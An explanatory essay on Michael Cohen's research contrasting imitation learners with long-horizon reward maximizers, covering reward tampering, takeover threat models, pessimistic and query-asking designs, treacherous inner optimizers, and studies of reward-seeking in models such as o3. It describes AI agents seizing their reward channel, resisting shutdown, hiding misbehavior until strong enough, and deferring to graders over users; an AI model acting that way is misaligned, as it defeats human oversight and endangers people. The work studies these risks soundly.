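# Michael Cohen's case for imitation learners over long-horizon reinforcement learning agents

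## The two kinds of learner, and why Cohen expects reward maximizers to take over their reward

Michael K. Cohen researches AI safety, the study of how to keep capable AI systems from doing serious harm. His central claim is that a sufficiently capable AI that picks its actions to maximize reward over a long horizon would probably seize control of whatever process delivers the reward, which humanity would probably not survive, whereas one that has learned to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. Cohen worked out much of this with Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind, first as a doctoral student at Oxford and later as a postdoctoral fellow at Berkeley. The distinction matters in practice because developers use both methods on the same language models, first training them to continue human text, which is imitation, and then training them further on reward.

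Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) designs an agent that plans for the worst case and defers to a human mentor. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), published in a journal in 2022, applies related ideas to an imitator that asks for help when unsure. The argument against reward maximizers appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2022. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Science* that developers be barred from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when developers apply reward to an imitator. Cohen and Hutter (2025) answered six arguments that imitators are dangerous in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) simplified the pessimistic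 agent from 2020 in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*.

### Reward, horizon and imitation

Suppose a household buys a machine that cooks dinner, and every evening the family enters a score between 0 and 1. A reinforcement learning (RL) agent running the machine would choose its actions (which dish, how much salt, when to serve) to get the highest scores, which are its reward. Nobody tells the agent what the family likes, so it has to work that out using world-models, which are hypotheses about what it will observe and what reward it will get after each action. One world-model might be that the family rewards salt, and another that it rewards eating before seven. Say the agent starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. It then serves an unsalted dinner early and gets a high score, which had a 20 percent chance under the salt hypothesis and an 80 percent chance under the early-dinner hypothesis.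 Its credences move to 0.2 and 0.8. These updated credences are called posterior weights.

The horizon is how far into the future the agent counts reward when it chooses an action. With a horizon of one dinner, it cooks whatever it expects to score best tonight. With a horizon of a year, it will sometimes risk a bad dinner by trying an unfamiliar recipe, because what it learns can improve hundreds of later dinners. Theorists, including Ebtekar and Cohen, often express this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, multiplying a reward s steps ahead by γ^s. At γ = 0.999, most of the weight falls on the next thousand steps or so.

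An imitation learner in the same kitchen gets no score. It watches a demonstrator, say the grandmother who used to do the cooking, and learns to act as she would. It learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action given what has happened so far. If she made soup on seven cold nights in ten, a good imitator makes soup on a cold night with probability 0.7. The RL agent also has a policy, but anything that raises its score counts as an improvement, including tapping in its own score once the family has left the room. The same act would be a mistake for the imitator, since the grandmother never did it.

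### The magic box

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) presents a thought experiment about a magic box that always correctly displays, as a number between 0 and 1, how good the world is compared with how good it could be. Designers point a camera at the box, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The argument therefore doesn't depend on bad measurement. Worries about reward often do, as when designers reward GDP or clicks and get something nobody wanted.

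In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says he has seen no convincing proposal for simply instructing an agent to make the world better, though he doesn't call it impossible. The program works with actions and observations, and it is unclear where an English sentence would enter the procedure that selects among the actions. The designers also can't give the agent a finished model of its surroundings, as they can for chess. Nobody has written one for the real world, so the agent must learn for itself where reward comes from.

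Two models fit everything the agent has seen: a distal model, in which reward equals the number on the box, and a proximal model, in which reward equals the number the camera reads. ("Distal" and "proximal" mean far from and near to the agent's own computation.) The two numbers are the same until someone or something gets between the box and the camera. Bayesian updating multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the data, and that ratio has been exactly 1 for every reading so far. The odds therefore stay where the agent's starting assumptions set them, however many readings it collects in which the two numbers match.

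The podcast's hosts suggest that the designers could block the camera a few times during training and mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen replies that the marking must also reach the agent through some physical signal, such as a button. The data would then fit a slightly longer proximal model, in which reward is what the camera sees except when someone presses the button. Enough interventions like this might make the proximal model so cumbersome that the agent never gives it much weight, and Cohen says he would like to see people investigate whether that works.

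The agent can test which model is right by writing "1" on a piece of paper, holding it in front of the camera, and seeing which number it receives as reward. To illustrate how strong the incentive is, suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent gives the two models equal credence, and it cares about the next 1,000 steps. Suppose also that the test takes one step, in which the agent earns nothing. Without the test, it expects a total reward of 600. With the test, it has 999 steps left, and it can collect 1 on each if the proximal model is right or go back to 0.6 if the distal model is right. It therefore expects an average of 0.8 a step, or 799.2 in total, which is about 200 more than without the test.

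With a horizon of one step, the same test gives up 0.6 in reward and gains nothing. In this example, it breaks even at a horizon of only four steps. With 1,000 steps ahead, the test is worthwhile even if the agent's credence in the proximal model is only about 1 in 670.

When the agent runs the test, the box still shows 0.6, but the camera sees 1 and the agent receives a reward of 1. The distal model predicted 0.6, so the agent discards it. No experiment could refute the proximal model this way, because every reward the agent gets comes through the camera. From then on, the agent chooses actions to control what the camera sees, and the state of the world matters to it only as a means to that end.

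### The six assumptions

The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through one by one in the interview:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a human does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so understands what information is worth and what it costs.
3. It does not start out with a large bias toward the distal model and against the proximal one.
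4. The test that separates the two models is cheap.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, such as gaining enough power to secure the reward for good, then an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent in a contest, if winning is possible.

The first four assumptions lead to tampering, and the third matters most among them because whether it holds depends on the system. Cohen grants that it fails for a chess program, since "reward comes from winning at chess" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving planet Earth, a computer on it, and a memory cell that records the result of a simulated game. But an agent that already has to model cameras, computers and people to do its job can represent the proximal model with little added complexity. When Cohen put deliberately generous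 odds on each assumption failing, he gave the second, third and fourth the highest odds.

Under the last two assumptions, tampering leads to catastrophe. Putting a piece of paper in front of a camera harms nobody, but people would notice it and switch the agent off, and an agent with a long horizon would lose a great deal of reward. One of the hosts objects that it would be easier for the agent to rewrite the memory cell that stores the reward than to take over the world. Cohen replies that rewriting the cell isn't enough, because the agent would still expect someone to shut the computer down the next day. It has to keep everyone else away from whichever link in the chain it seizes.

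It also never makes the link so safe that it stops trying to protect it. Cohen and Hutter, writing in The Conversation, list asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans" among the things that could damage the camera, and more energy can always lower the risk a little further. If an agent can cut its chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million, it will, since nothing in its objective penalizes using energy. People need some of that energy to grow food. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the paper for general readers, this competition for resources kills us even though the agent bears no malice.

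Cohen thinks using other AI systems as guards does not help much. Guards that are also reward maximizers would take control of their own reward if they could, so the strongest agent can offer to secure every agent's reward, and the guards have no reason to refuse.

The fifth assumption deserves more suspicion than Cohen gives it. It shifts the burden of proof, because anything that nobody can rule out in theory counts as probably achievable. That may be reasonable for an agent far beyond human ability, but the assumption doesn't specify how far beyond. Cohen does not expect the argument to hold for systems only somewhat better than people, because they would lose reward by misbehaving visibly and getting caught.

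### Five ways out

Cohen and colleagues discuss five approaches that might avoid the problem, and their biggest concerns about each. Most of the approaches would work by making one of the assumptions false.

Myopia, a very short horizon, makes the fourth assumption fail, as the one-step example showed, but it is hard to say how short the horizon must be. An agent that counts only the next hour's reward may still be unsafe, because if it could disable the clock in an hour and a half, the hour might never end. Cohen has proposed shutting the agent and its human operator in a sealed room and having the agent count only the reward it gets before the door opens. If the room works as designed, no action the agent takes can affect the outside world in time to change the reward it counts, so the fifth assumption fails as well.

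Risk aversion gives up the second assumption. The agent plans for the worst outcome it finds plausible, so novel schemes look bad to it. Quantilization has the agent imitate a person on a good day, for instance one doing better than 90 percent of that person's usual performance. The imitator is uncertain about what people would do, and a strong optimizer can exploit that uncertainty. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent learns from human behavior instead of reward, inferring a goal and then pursuing it. The original problem can recur here, because human actions reliably cause a record of human-like actions to enter the machine. An agent that mistook this effect for the goal would seize the machine to keep such records coming. Cohen allows that an agent might initially find this hypothesis less plausible than its counterpart in RL.

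The argument doesn't apply to imitation learners, because they get no reward to tamper with. Cohen says in the interview that nobody has ever taken over the world, so an imitator that did so would be making "a pretty egregious error." His ideal outcome is that everyone "just sticks with imitation learning," and he offers the other designs in case they won't. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* gives the reason they might not. Its pessimistic agent could plausibly outperform some of its mentors, which is the case for choosing it over an imitator, though Cohen and Hutter argue this only informally.

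### Do trained agents pursue reward at all?

The best-known objection comes from the alignment researcher Alex Turner, in the essay "Reward is not the optimization target." Turner disputes the magic box's premise that a trained agent is trying to get reward.

On Turner's account, reward is something that happens to an agent during training and strengthens whatever computations came just before it. A robot that gets reward for putting trash in a bin will mostly have been computing things about trash and bins, so training strengthens those computations. Later the robot may learn that a certain button triggers the reward, but Turner sees no reason why it should press the button. The robot has come to care about getting trash into the bin, and pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead, so less trash would end up there. Training does select for high reward, but it selects just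 as hard for everything that reliably went along with reward. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet most people do not organize their lives around doing so.

Turner accepts the conclusion for AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment, favors the simpler ones, and maximizes expected reward by definition. He doubts that any real training process leads toward AIXI. Ebtekar and Cohen disagree and treat AIXI as an idealization of the preference for simplicity that large neural networks show. Much of the dispute depends on this question, which neither side has settled.

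When the hosts of Hear This Idea raise Turner's objection, Cohen first answers without the word "reward." He describes an agent that plays an endless series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds of each. To do well, it must use the first rounds of each game to learn what counts as success, so it must treat something it observes, probably the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal. His argument depends only on this, because whatever the agent ultimately wants, the score reaches it through a physical channel it can interfere with. His second point is that an agent is unlikely to become far better than any human at collecting reward without trying to. Where one does, as in chess, he says that the third assumption has failed and that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same agent.

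Cohen calls evolution a slow and rather stupid optimizer that has not finished optimizing humans. It can only test a trait in real lives, and sperm banks have not existed long enough for humans to evolve a response to them. But an RL algorithm with a model of the world can train a policy on situations that have never occurred.

A well-known case seems to favor Turner. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run right. Cohen discusses a near-identical example and sees the failure as a sign of limited ability, because a better agent would notice that running right no longer brought reward and would change course. But an agent can notice this only if it still receives reward, and Cohen concedes that in some of these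 experiments it does not.

Given that concession, the reply to Turner is strong for agents that keep learning their goal from feedback while they work, but much weaker for systems whose goals formed in training and which then run without a reward signal. Cohen notes that ChatGPT's users cannot enter rewards while using it. He expects systems without a reward signal to be of limited use in some settings, but this is a forecast about what developers will want to build, which the magic box cannot support.

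*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI evaluation organization Apollo Research, provides some experimental evidence on Turner's half of the dispute. A model that tries to do the task and a model that seeks the grader's approval behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers therefore trained models on synthetic documents that changed their beliefs about what the grader rewards, so that those beliefs conflicted with what users or developers wanted, and counted how often the models followed each. Successive snapshots of OpenAI's o3, from an RL run without safety training, often followed the grader on coding and alignment tasks, and did so more as training went on. In a second model, deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its grading, the average shift toward the grader was 86 percent, compared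 with 33 percent in the unmodified version.

This counts against the idea that RL leaves a model indifferent to its grader. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because a language model has read about reward before RL begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward that it already has. He still separates two things that people call "reward hacking." One is finding an unintended way to score well on a task, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. The other is pursuing the reward signal itself at the expense of the task, and only this resembles holding a card in front of the camera. The o3 result lies somewhere between the two. On single tasks, the snapshots deferred to what they believed a grader wanted, but the study did not measure whether they would seize control of the grading process or plan over a long horizon to keep it.

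More recent news points the other way. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is an improvement for the systems people use now, but it does little to test Cohen's argument, which predicts that an agent capable enough to understand its situation, but not yet able to resist shutdown, will avoid doing anything that looks bad. This also makes the argument hard to refute by observing models, so the case has to rest mostly on its assumptions.

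## Formal designs that ask a human when they are unsure

The pessimistic agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* maximizes reward over a long horizon, but it would probably not hold a card in front of the camera to test whether that brings reward. Cohen and Hutter later designed an imitator with the same kind of caution.

### The pessimistic agent

The agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and keeps the most likely ones until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β. Suppose β is 0.95 and four world-models have weights 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04. The first two add up to 0.90, so the agent also keeps the third and ignores the fourth. It then calculates the reward each plan would get under each of the three remaining models, on a scale from 0 to 1, and takes the lowest as the plan's value. In symbols, it follows the policy π that maximizes min V(π, ν),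 where ν ranges over the world-models it has kept.

Say a familiar plan is worth 0.6 in the first two worlds and 0.5 in the third, while a novel plan is worth 0.9 in the first two and 0 in the third. An ordinary maximizer would choose the novel plan. The pessimist compares the plans' worst cases, 0.5 and 0, and stays with the familiar one.

Such an agent would learn little on its own, because it would rarely try anything new. It can therefore defer to a human mentor, who then chooses the action. At each step the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor, in proportion to their posterior weights, and calculates the value of the modeled mentor's policy in that world. It defers if this value exceeds the pessimistic value of its own best plan by more than a random positive margin. For example, if the two values are 0.8 and 0.5 and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent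 defers with probability 0.15. It also defers whenever all its plans are worth 0 in the worst case.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy is in the limit at least as valuable as the mentor's, while the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to 0. The result does not bound how long this takes.

Their safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E (within a limit on how much computation it takes to recognize E), a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause it:

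P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

Here w is the prior weight of the true world-model and c is a positive constant that depends on E. The designers don't have to describe E, or even think of it. The proof uses a twin of the true world-model that matches it exactly until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterward. Everything the agent observes before E fits both models equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays at c. In the magic box, the agent couldn't rule out a dangerous hypothesis for the same reason, but here this makes the agent cautious. As long as the twin is among the world-models the agent has kept, any action that causes E is worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent either does something else or defers to the mentor, who might still cause E.

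This can require extreme pessimism. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, a 99 percent guarantee requires β to be within 10⁻¹¹ of 1. A long initial period in which the mentor chooses every action would usually raise the weight on the truth, so less pessimism would be needed. The theorem also applies to good novelties as well as bad ones, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unprecedented disaster may also avoid trying a new cure.

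Cohen and Hutter apply the idea to reward tampering only informally. If the agent keeps both a world-model in which the camera determines reward and one in which its operators' satisfaction does, the worst-case value of tampering is no higher than its value under the satisfaction model, and that value is presumably low. They advise readers to take the worry about tampering more seriously than this reassurance.

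The reason to build a pessimistic agent rather than an imitator was the hope that it would outperform its mentor, and Cohen and Hutter prove that it does in a toy case. The mentor flips a fair coin at every step, earning 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whereas an imitator would keep flipping the coin. For realistic settings, they ask how often people fail to exploit patterns that their own observations make 99 percent likely to be real. They hesitantly answer "very often," and a 99 percent pessimistic agent should exploit such patterns. This is plausible, but nobody has been able to check it because the agent can only be run with a very simple set of world-models.

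### An imitator that acts only on agreement

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which Cohen and Hutter wrote with Neel Nanda, drops reward. Their imitator acts in an environment that never restarts, whereas earlier theory on imitation assumed restarts, as if a self-driving system got a new car after every crash. The imitator never stops learning, and at any step it may query the demonstrator, letting her choose the action.

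The imitator holds a set of hypotheses about the demonstrator's policy and updates their weights only on the steps where the demonstrator acts. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight, and its top set contains each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

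Suppose three hypotheses have weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the imitator can take action A or B. The hypotheses assign A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and each assigns the remaining probability to B. With α = 0.05, all three belong to the top set. The lowest probability is 0.1 for each action, so the imitator queries the demonstrator with probability 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. With α = 0.15, the third hypothesis drops out because its weight, 0.1, is less than 0.15 times the total weight of 1. The lowest probabilities become 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B, and the query probability falls to 0.1. A smaller α therefore makes the imitator more cautious and takes up more of the demonstrator's time.

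### What the theorems guarantee

Let w now stand for the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy, |A| for the number of actions, and θₜ for the query probability at step t. Theorem 1 limits the querying:

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The sum covers the imitator's whole lifetime, so a finite total means that querying must become rare, though it doesn't have to stop. For example, if θₜ shrank as 1/√t, the sum of cubes would be finite, but the queries would go on forever at longer and longer intervals.

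Theorem 2 says that the truth probably never leaves the top set:

P(the true policy is in the top set at every step) ≥ 1 − α/w

Theorem 5 is the safety result. Let p be the probability that some bad event would happen within t steps if the demonstrator chose every action. Let s be the right-hand side of Theorem 1, and let x = (t²s / 27p)^(1/3). Then

P(the event happens and the true policy stays in the top set) ≤ t²s / (27 · [log x − log log(1 + x)]³)

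If the demonstrator would have been extremely unlikely to cause the event, the imitator is unlikely to cause it too. The bound goes to 0 as p does, but very slowly, because it depends on p only through a logarithm. The theorem also requires a "fair" setting, in which neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to whether a person or the machine chose the earlier actions.

The three-hypothesis example shows where the bound comes from. Suppose the first hypothesis is true, so the demonstrator chooses B 10 percent of the time. With α = 0.05, the imitator chooses B by itself with probability 0.1. It also queries the demonstrator with probability 0.8, and she chooses B in 10 percent of those cases, which adds 0.08. The total is 0.18, or 1.8 times her own rate. In general, while the true policy is in the top set, no action is more than 1 + θₜ times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator.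 These factors multiply over time, so the guarantee depends on the query probability falling. An action she would never take stays at probability 0 throughout.

### The travel agency

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator in a simulated travel agency, where the demonstrator chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. For each request she makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She says yes to each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. Four features for each of three clients make 12 probabilities, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, hypotheses about her policy. A client quits once some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's own preferences do.

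With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator averaged about 487 queries per 32,768-step run across 20 random seeds, and no client ever quit. A client asks for a recommendation on three steps in eight, so the imitator handled roughly 96 percent of requests without querying.

Theorem 1's bound is far too loose to predict this. With 17 actions (16 combinations of features, plus doing nothing) and equal prior weights, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum it limits cannot exceed 32,768, because there are 32,768 steps and each contributes at most 1. Theorem 5's bound contains the same large number, so for it to fall below 1 here, the demonstrator's own probability of causing the event would have to be less than about 1 in 10^(10¹⁹). Theorem 2 is much more useful because it limits the chance that the true policy ever leaves the top set to about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

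The simulation suggests that the query bound is very loose, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they don't know whether its dependence on α can be improved. But the simulation is an easy case, because the true policy is among the hypotheses by construction and none of the hypotheses behaves well for years before doing something terrible.

### A hypothesis that waits

Cohen (2021) argues in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, that the design can handle a hypothesis about the demonstrator that contains an inner optimizer. An inner optimizer is a part of the system that pursues a goal of its own, and the "inner alignment problem" is the danger that training produces one. The optimizer would predict the demonstrator's actions correctly to keep the hypothesis's weight high, then predict a harmful action when having the imitator take it would serve the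 optimizer's goal.

Suppose a treacherous hypothesis has weight 0.9, the true one has weight 0.1, and α is 0.01. They make the same predictions for a thousand steps, so the demonstrator's choices don't change their relative weights. Then the treacherous hypothesis assigns probability 1 to her wiring the company's money abroad, and the true one assigns probability 1 to her answering an email. An imitator that averaged its hypotheses would wire the money with probability 0.9. Under the minimum rule, every action has probability 0 because at least one hypothesis rules it out, so the imitator queries the demonstrator with probability 1. She answers the email, which the treacherous hypothesis had ruled out, so that hypothesis's weight falls to 0.

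A subtler hypothesis could split its prediction evenly between the two actions. The imitator would then answer the email by itself half the time and query the other half. If it didn't query, the hypothesis would survive, but the money would still be safe.

This depends on the true hypothesis being in the top set. With α = 0.2, its weight of 0.1 would be too low for it to be included, and the imitator would wire the money without asking anyone.

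### Can the true policy stay in the top set?

Every theorem assumes realizability, meaning that the demonstrator's true policy is among the hypotheses the imitator considers. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is infeasible in many realistic settings, because any computer model of a person will differ from the person. They think a good approximation would plausibly be enough, but they have not proved it. In the post, Cohen points out that imitation at least avoids the familiar problem that an agent modeling the whole world must also model itself. An imitator avoids this because it can be bigger than the person it models.

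The gap could still be serious, because Theorem 2 relies on evidence tending not to count against the truth in the long run, and this isn't guaranteed for an approximation. If each demonstration favored a treacherous hypothesis over the best honest approximation by only 1 percent, 3,000 demonstrations would multiply the odds in favor of the treacherous one by about 10¹³. The honest approximation could then drop out of the top set.

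Even with realizability, someone has to choose α, which should be a few orders of magnitude below w. Nobody knows w, and the paper offers no general way to estimate it. Setting α too high risks excluding the true model, and lowering it makes the imitator query the human more often. If α is always a hundredth of w, halving w makes the bound in Theorem 1 about 16 times as large. As with the pessimistic agent, an initial period of demonstrations can help by raising the weight on the true model before the imitator starts to act.

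Koen Holtman, commenting under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, constructed a case in which a bad choice of α could get the demonstrator killed. There are ten billion equally weighted policies. One is the demonstrator's, and the others are planners, each with its own goal. The demonstrator has a hammer and will smash the machine if it does anything odd, so every planner picks the expected action until she is distracted, then picks the action that kills her. With α = 10⁻⁴, the top set holds only 10,000 policies, and the demonstrator's has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. With α below 10⁻¹⁰, the top set includes all ten billion, and the disagreement between the demonstrator's policy and the planners triggers a query. Holtman accepted that the design works in that case.

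Cohen also replied that wrong policies lose their weight once they err. Holtman answered that this is too late if the first error kills the person who answers the queries. Later queries would return no action, and the imitator would converge on a demonstrator who does nothing. Holtman is right, but his point doesn't contradict the theorems, because Theorem 2 guarantees nothing when α is larger than w.

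### How many queries would safety cost?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a harder problem. Suppose there are N hypotheses, and each false one makes a false prediction at a different step. The imitator can't tell whether the hypothesis that disagrees at a given step is the true one, so it may have to query about N times, or roughly 1/w, where w is the prior probability of the true hypothesis. Christiano thought w was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴) for a realistic model of a person, which would make the number of queries impractical.

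Cohen called this case "pretty preposterous" as a description of the real world. Most wrong hypotheses are wrong about ordinary things, and he guessed that a single paragraph of text would eliminate at least half of those that start with more weight than the truth. At that rate, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. The important quantity afterward is the weight of the surviving treacherous hypotheses relative to that of the truth.

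The two disagreed about that ratio. Cohen's best guess was that the honest hypothesis is simpler, because a treacherous one has to compute what the human would do and also when to betray. Christiano replied that part of a program can be longer than the shortest way of writing the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and run it. He said that if the models are a trillion bits long, it wouldn't be surprising for the honest one to be 100 bits longer than a treacherous one. There could then be about 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous hypotheses simpler than the honest one.

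Cohen's other reply was that one query can expose every hypothesis that errs at the same step, and some moments are much better for betrayal than others. Spreading the betrayals out would exhaust the humans with queries, but no single treacherous hypothesis gains by helping to do so. Christiano objected that a competent planner would avoid a moment when many hypotheses were likely to betray, because a query was likely then. Cohen answered that a query comes whenever a hypothesis in the top set errs, so a hypothesis can't avoid one by waiting for a different moment to betray.

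Vanessa Kosoy, who had worked on similar designs, sketched an algorithm for the simpler case of a demonstrator who never acts at random. It needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ queries, where ε is the total prior weight of the malign hypotheses and δ is a lower limit on the weight of the true one. Christiano agreed that this settled the question for that case, but he thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ was 2¹⁰⁰ or more, and nobody in the thread could rule this out. The exchange did not refute Cohen's argument that a small enough α blocks the betrayals, but whether it would be practical for people to answer all the queries remains open.

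Kosoy also noted that the theorems cover only the actions the imitator outputs. A malign hypothesis might instead exploit the physical side effects of the computation that evaluates it. Cohen agreed that this was worth noting.

### From an ideal learner to a neural network

Computing the top set exactly requires weighing every hypothesis against every demonstration, which is infeasible for any hypothesis class rich enough to describe a person. Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment," first objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by making the imitator a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew the objection after another researcher, Rohin Shah, explained that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which could still select a treacherous hypothesis.

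Hubinger still thought most of the danger lay in the difference between Bayesian updating and gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments. Gradient descent produces one network, so there is no second hypothesis to compare it with. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and asking a human when their outputs differ. Hubinger answered that networks from the same training process tend to make the same mistakes, and Vlad Mikulik raised a similar worry. Cohen agreed that their errors might be correlated and said he claimed a solution only "in theory (i.e. for idealized Bayesian reasoning)."

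Cohen and colleagues later returned to this imitator as a possible base policy for reinforcement learning. The theorems don't cover the imitators that companies train, so any case that those are safe has to rest on informal arguments about what training is likely to produce.

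## Could a system trained to imitate humans contain a dangerous planner?

Cohen and Hutter published their general case for imitation in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. It starts from Cohen's point that nobody has ever taken over the world and adds that very few people who did would then let everyone die. An imitator that took control and allowed extinction would have mispredicted its demonstrator on both counts, and anyone could tell the two apart. Training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from a person, so Cohen and Hutter think anyone who predicts catastrophe must carefully defend every step of the prediction.

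Their argument shows how large the mistake would be, but not that training would catch it. Training compares the imitator with the demonstrator only in situations that appear in the data. An imitator could match a billion recorded decisions perfectly and still seize power in a situation the records don't contain. That would be a strange way to generalize from a billion examples of people not seizing power, and each opposing argument is an attempt to explain why a learner might do it anyway.

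### Unprecedented power

After Vasco Grilo shared Cohen and Hutter's preprint on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024, a commenter objected that nobody has taken over the world because nobody could, so history provides little evidence of what people would do with overwhelming power. The commenter still expected imitators to be safe, but only because they would be too weak to take over.

Someone in the thread replied to the commenter that most people have a limited appetite for power. On this view, a person who received $10 million would rather invest it than take big risks to turn it into $10 trillion, and a good imitator would have the same preference. The commenter answered that he would be surprised if fewer than 10 percent of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance to keep and spend it.

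The objection seriously weakens the claim about control. History is good evidence that an imitator with roughly human abilities would fail to take over, for the same reasons people have failed, but it is poor evidence about an imitator far more powerful than any demonstrator. The objection weakens the claim about extinction less, because people want their families to live whether or not they have power. The commenter himself was "pretty confident" that the vast majority of people would not want humanity to die out.

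Even if very few people would let humanity die, the risk grows with the number of imitators that have the power to do so. Suppose one person in 10,000 would, and imitators of people in general reproduce that proportion. If 10,000 of these imitators independently gained that power, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one chose extinction. The opening argument therefore works for imitators with roughly human power, or for imitators of well-chosen people. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) see no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the abilities of the people imitated. They count this as a drawback, but here it supports the case for safety.

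### A planner with a limit missing

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), the machine learning researcher David Krueger argues that because people plan, a flexible learner that imitates their decisions should learn something like their planning process, but won't copy it exactly. For instance, a person might plan over a limited horizon while the imitator learns to plan over an unlimited one. Such a planner would probably find power useful whatever its goal. Krueger was unsure how much this matters and noted that small mistakes might be harmless.

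Cohen and Hutter also consider a stronger form of the argument, in which a learner that favors simple explanations may settle on optimal behavior because doing something optimally is often a simpler idea than doing it as a human would. They reply that the learner has to explain all its data, and no human, however hard they tried, has ever acted optimally in the sense of first taking over the world to make sure of success. Even if a few recorded actions looked optimal, a model in which people act optimally in those contexts and like humans everywhere else would be needlessly complicated.

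Suppose the model with an unlimited horizon is ten bits simpler to describe than the model with a limited one, which makes it 1,024 times as likely at the start. Suppose also that whenever the demonstrator passes up a distant gain, the limited model gives that choice a probability of 0.99 and the unlimited model gives it 0.5. Each such choice multiplies the odds in favor of the limited model by 1.98, so after eleven of them it is the more likely model.

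Krueger and his critics disagree about whether the data contain enough choices like these. The reply works well against an optimal planner, which would behave unlike a person nearly all the time. Krueger's own example, a planner with human skill and no limit on its horizon, is harder to dismiss. It could pass for an ambitious person until it had a real chance at great power, and the records contain few such chances. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced learner to correct any small error that makes its explanation fit worse, but it can do this only where the data reveal the error.

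Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in 2023 that an imitator able to simulate a person's means-end reasoning must contain that ability itself. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator needs to simulate human reasoning, which is "a bit lazy," and that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. If the system simulates a plan to manufacture computers, it won't send any emails unless something else in the system acts on that plan.

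### Simulated beings that plant errors

Paul Christiano's essay "What does the universal prior actually look like?" (2016) concerns an idealized predictor that assigns a starting weight to every computable explanation of its data, however long the explanation takes to run. The weight halves with each extra bit in the explanation's program. Suppose the data come from a camera on Earth. The direct explanation consists of the laws of physics plus directions to the camera's place in the universe, which may take many bits. A rival explanation simulates a very simple universe until intelligent life evolves there. Its program can be short because it doesn't have to describe the beings that evolve.

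Christiano thinks some of those beings might realize that predictors elsewhere are using simple universes as hypotheses. They could simulate other civilizations, find data streams that important decisions depend on, and reproduce one where a short program would probably read it. The predictor would give their universe more weight as its predictions came true, and the beings would then plant an error when it suited them. For an imitator, the error would be an action no human would take, such as a step toward building an AI that serves the beings. The scheme doesn't have to be likely, because even a 1 percent probability that the beings attempt it adds less than 7 bits to the length of the explanation.

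Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings are unnecessary. To reproduce our data, the beings must pick our world from some distribution over important and exploitable worlds. Another explanation could draw from that distribution directly, without the beings or their betrayal, and Cohen and Hutter expect it to be much simpler. Including the beings doesn't shorten the directions to the camera either, because they have to find the same camera. And if they were the best explanation of the data, we should conclude that something similar is feeding us our own experiences.

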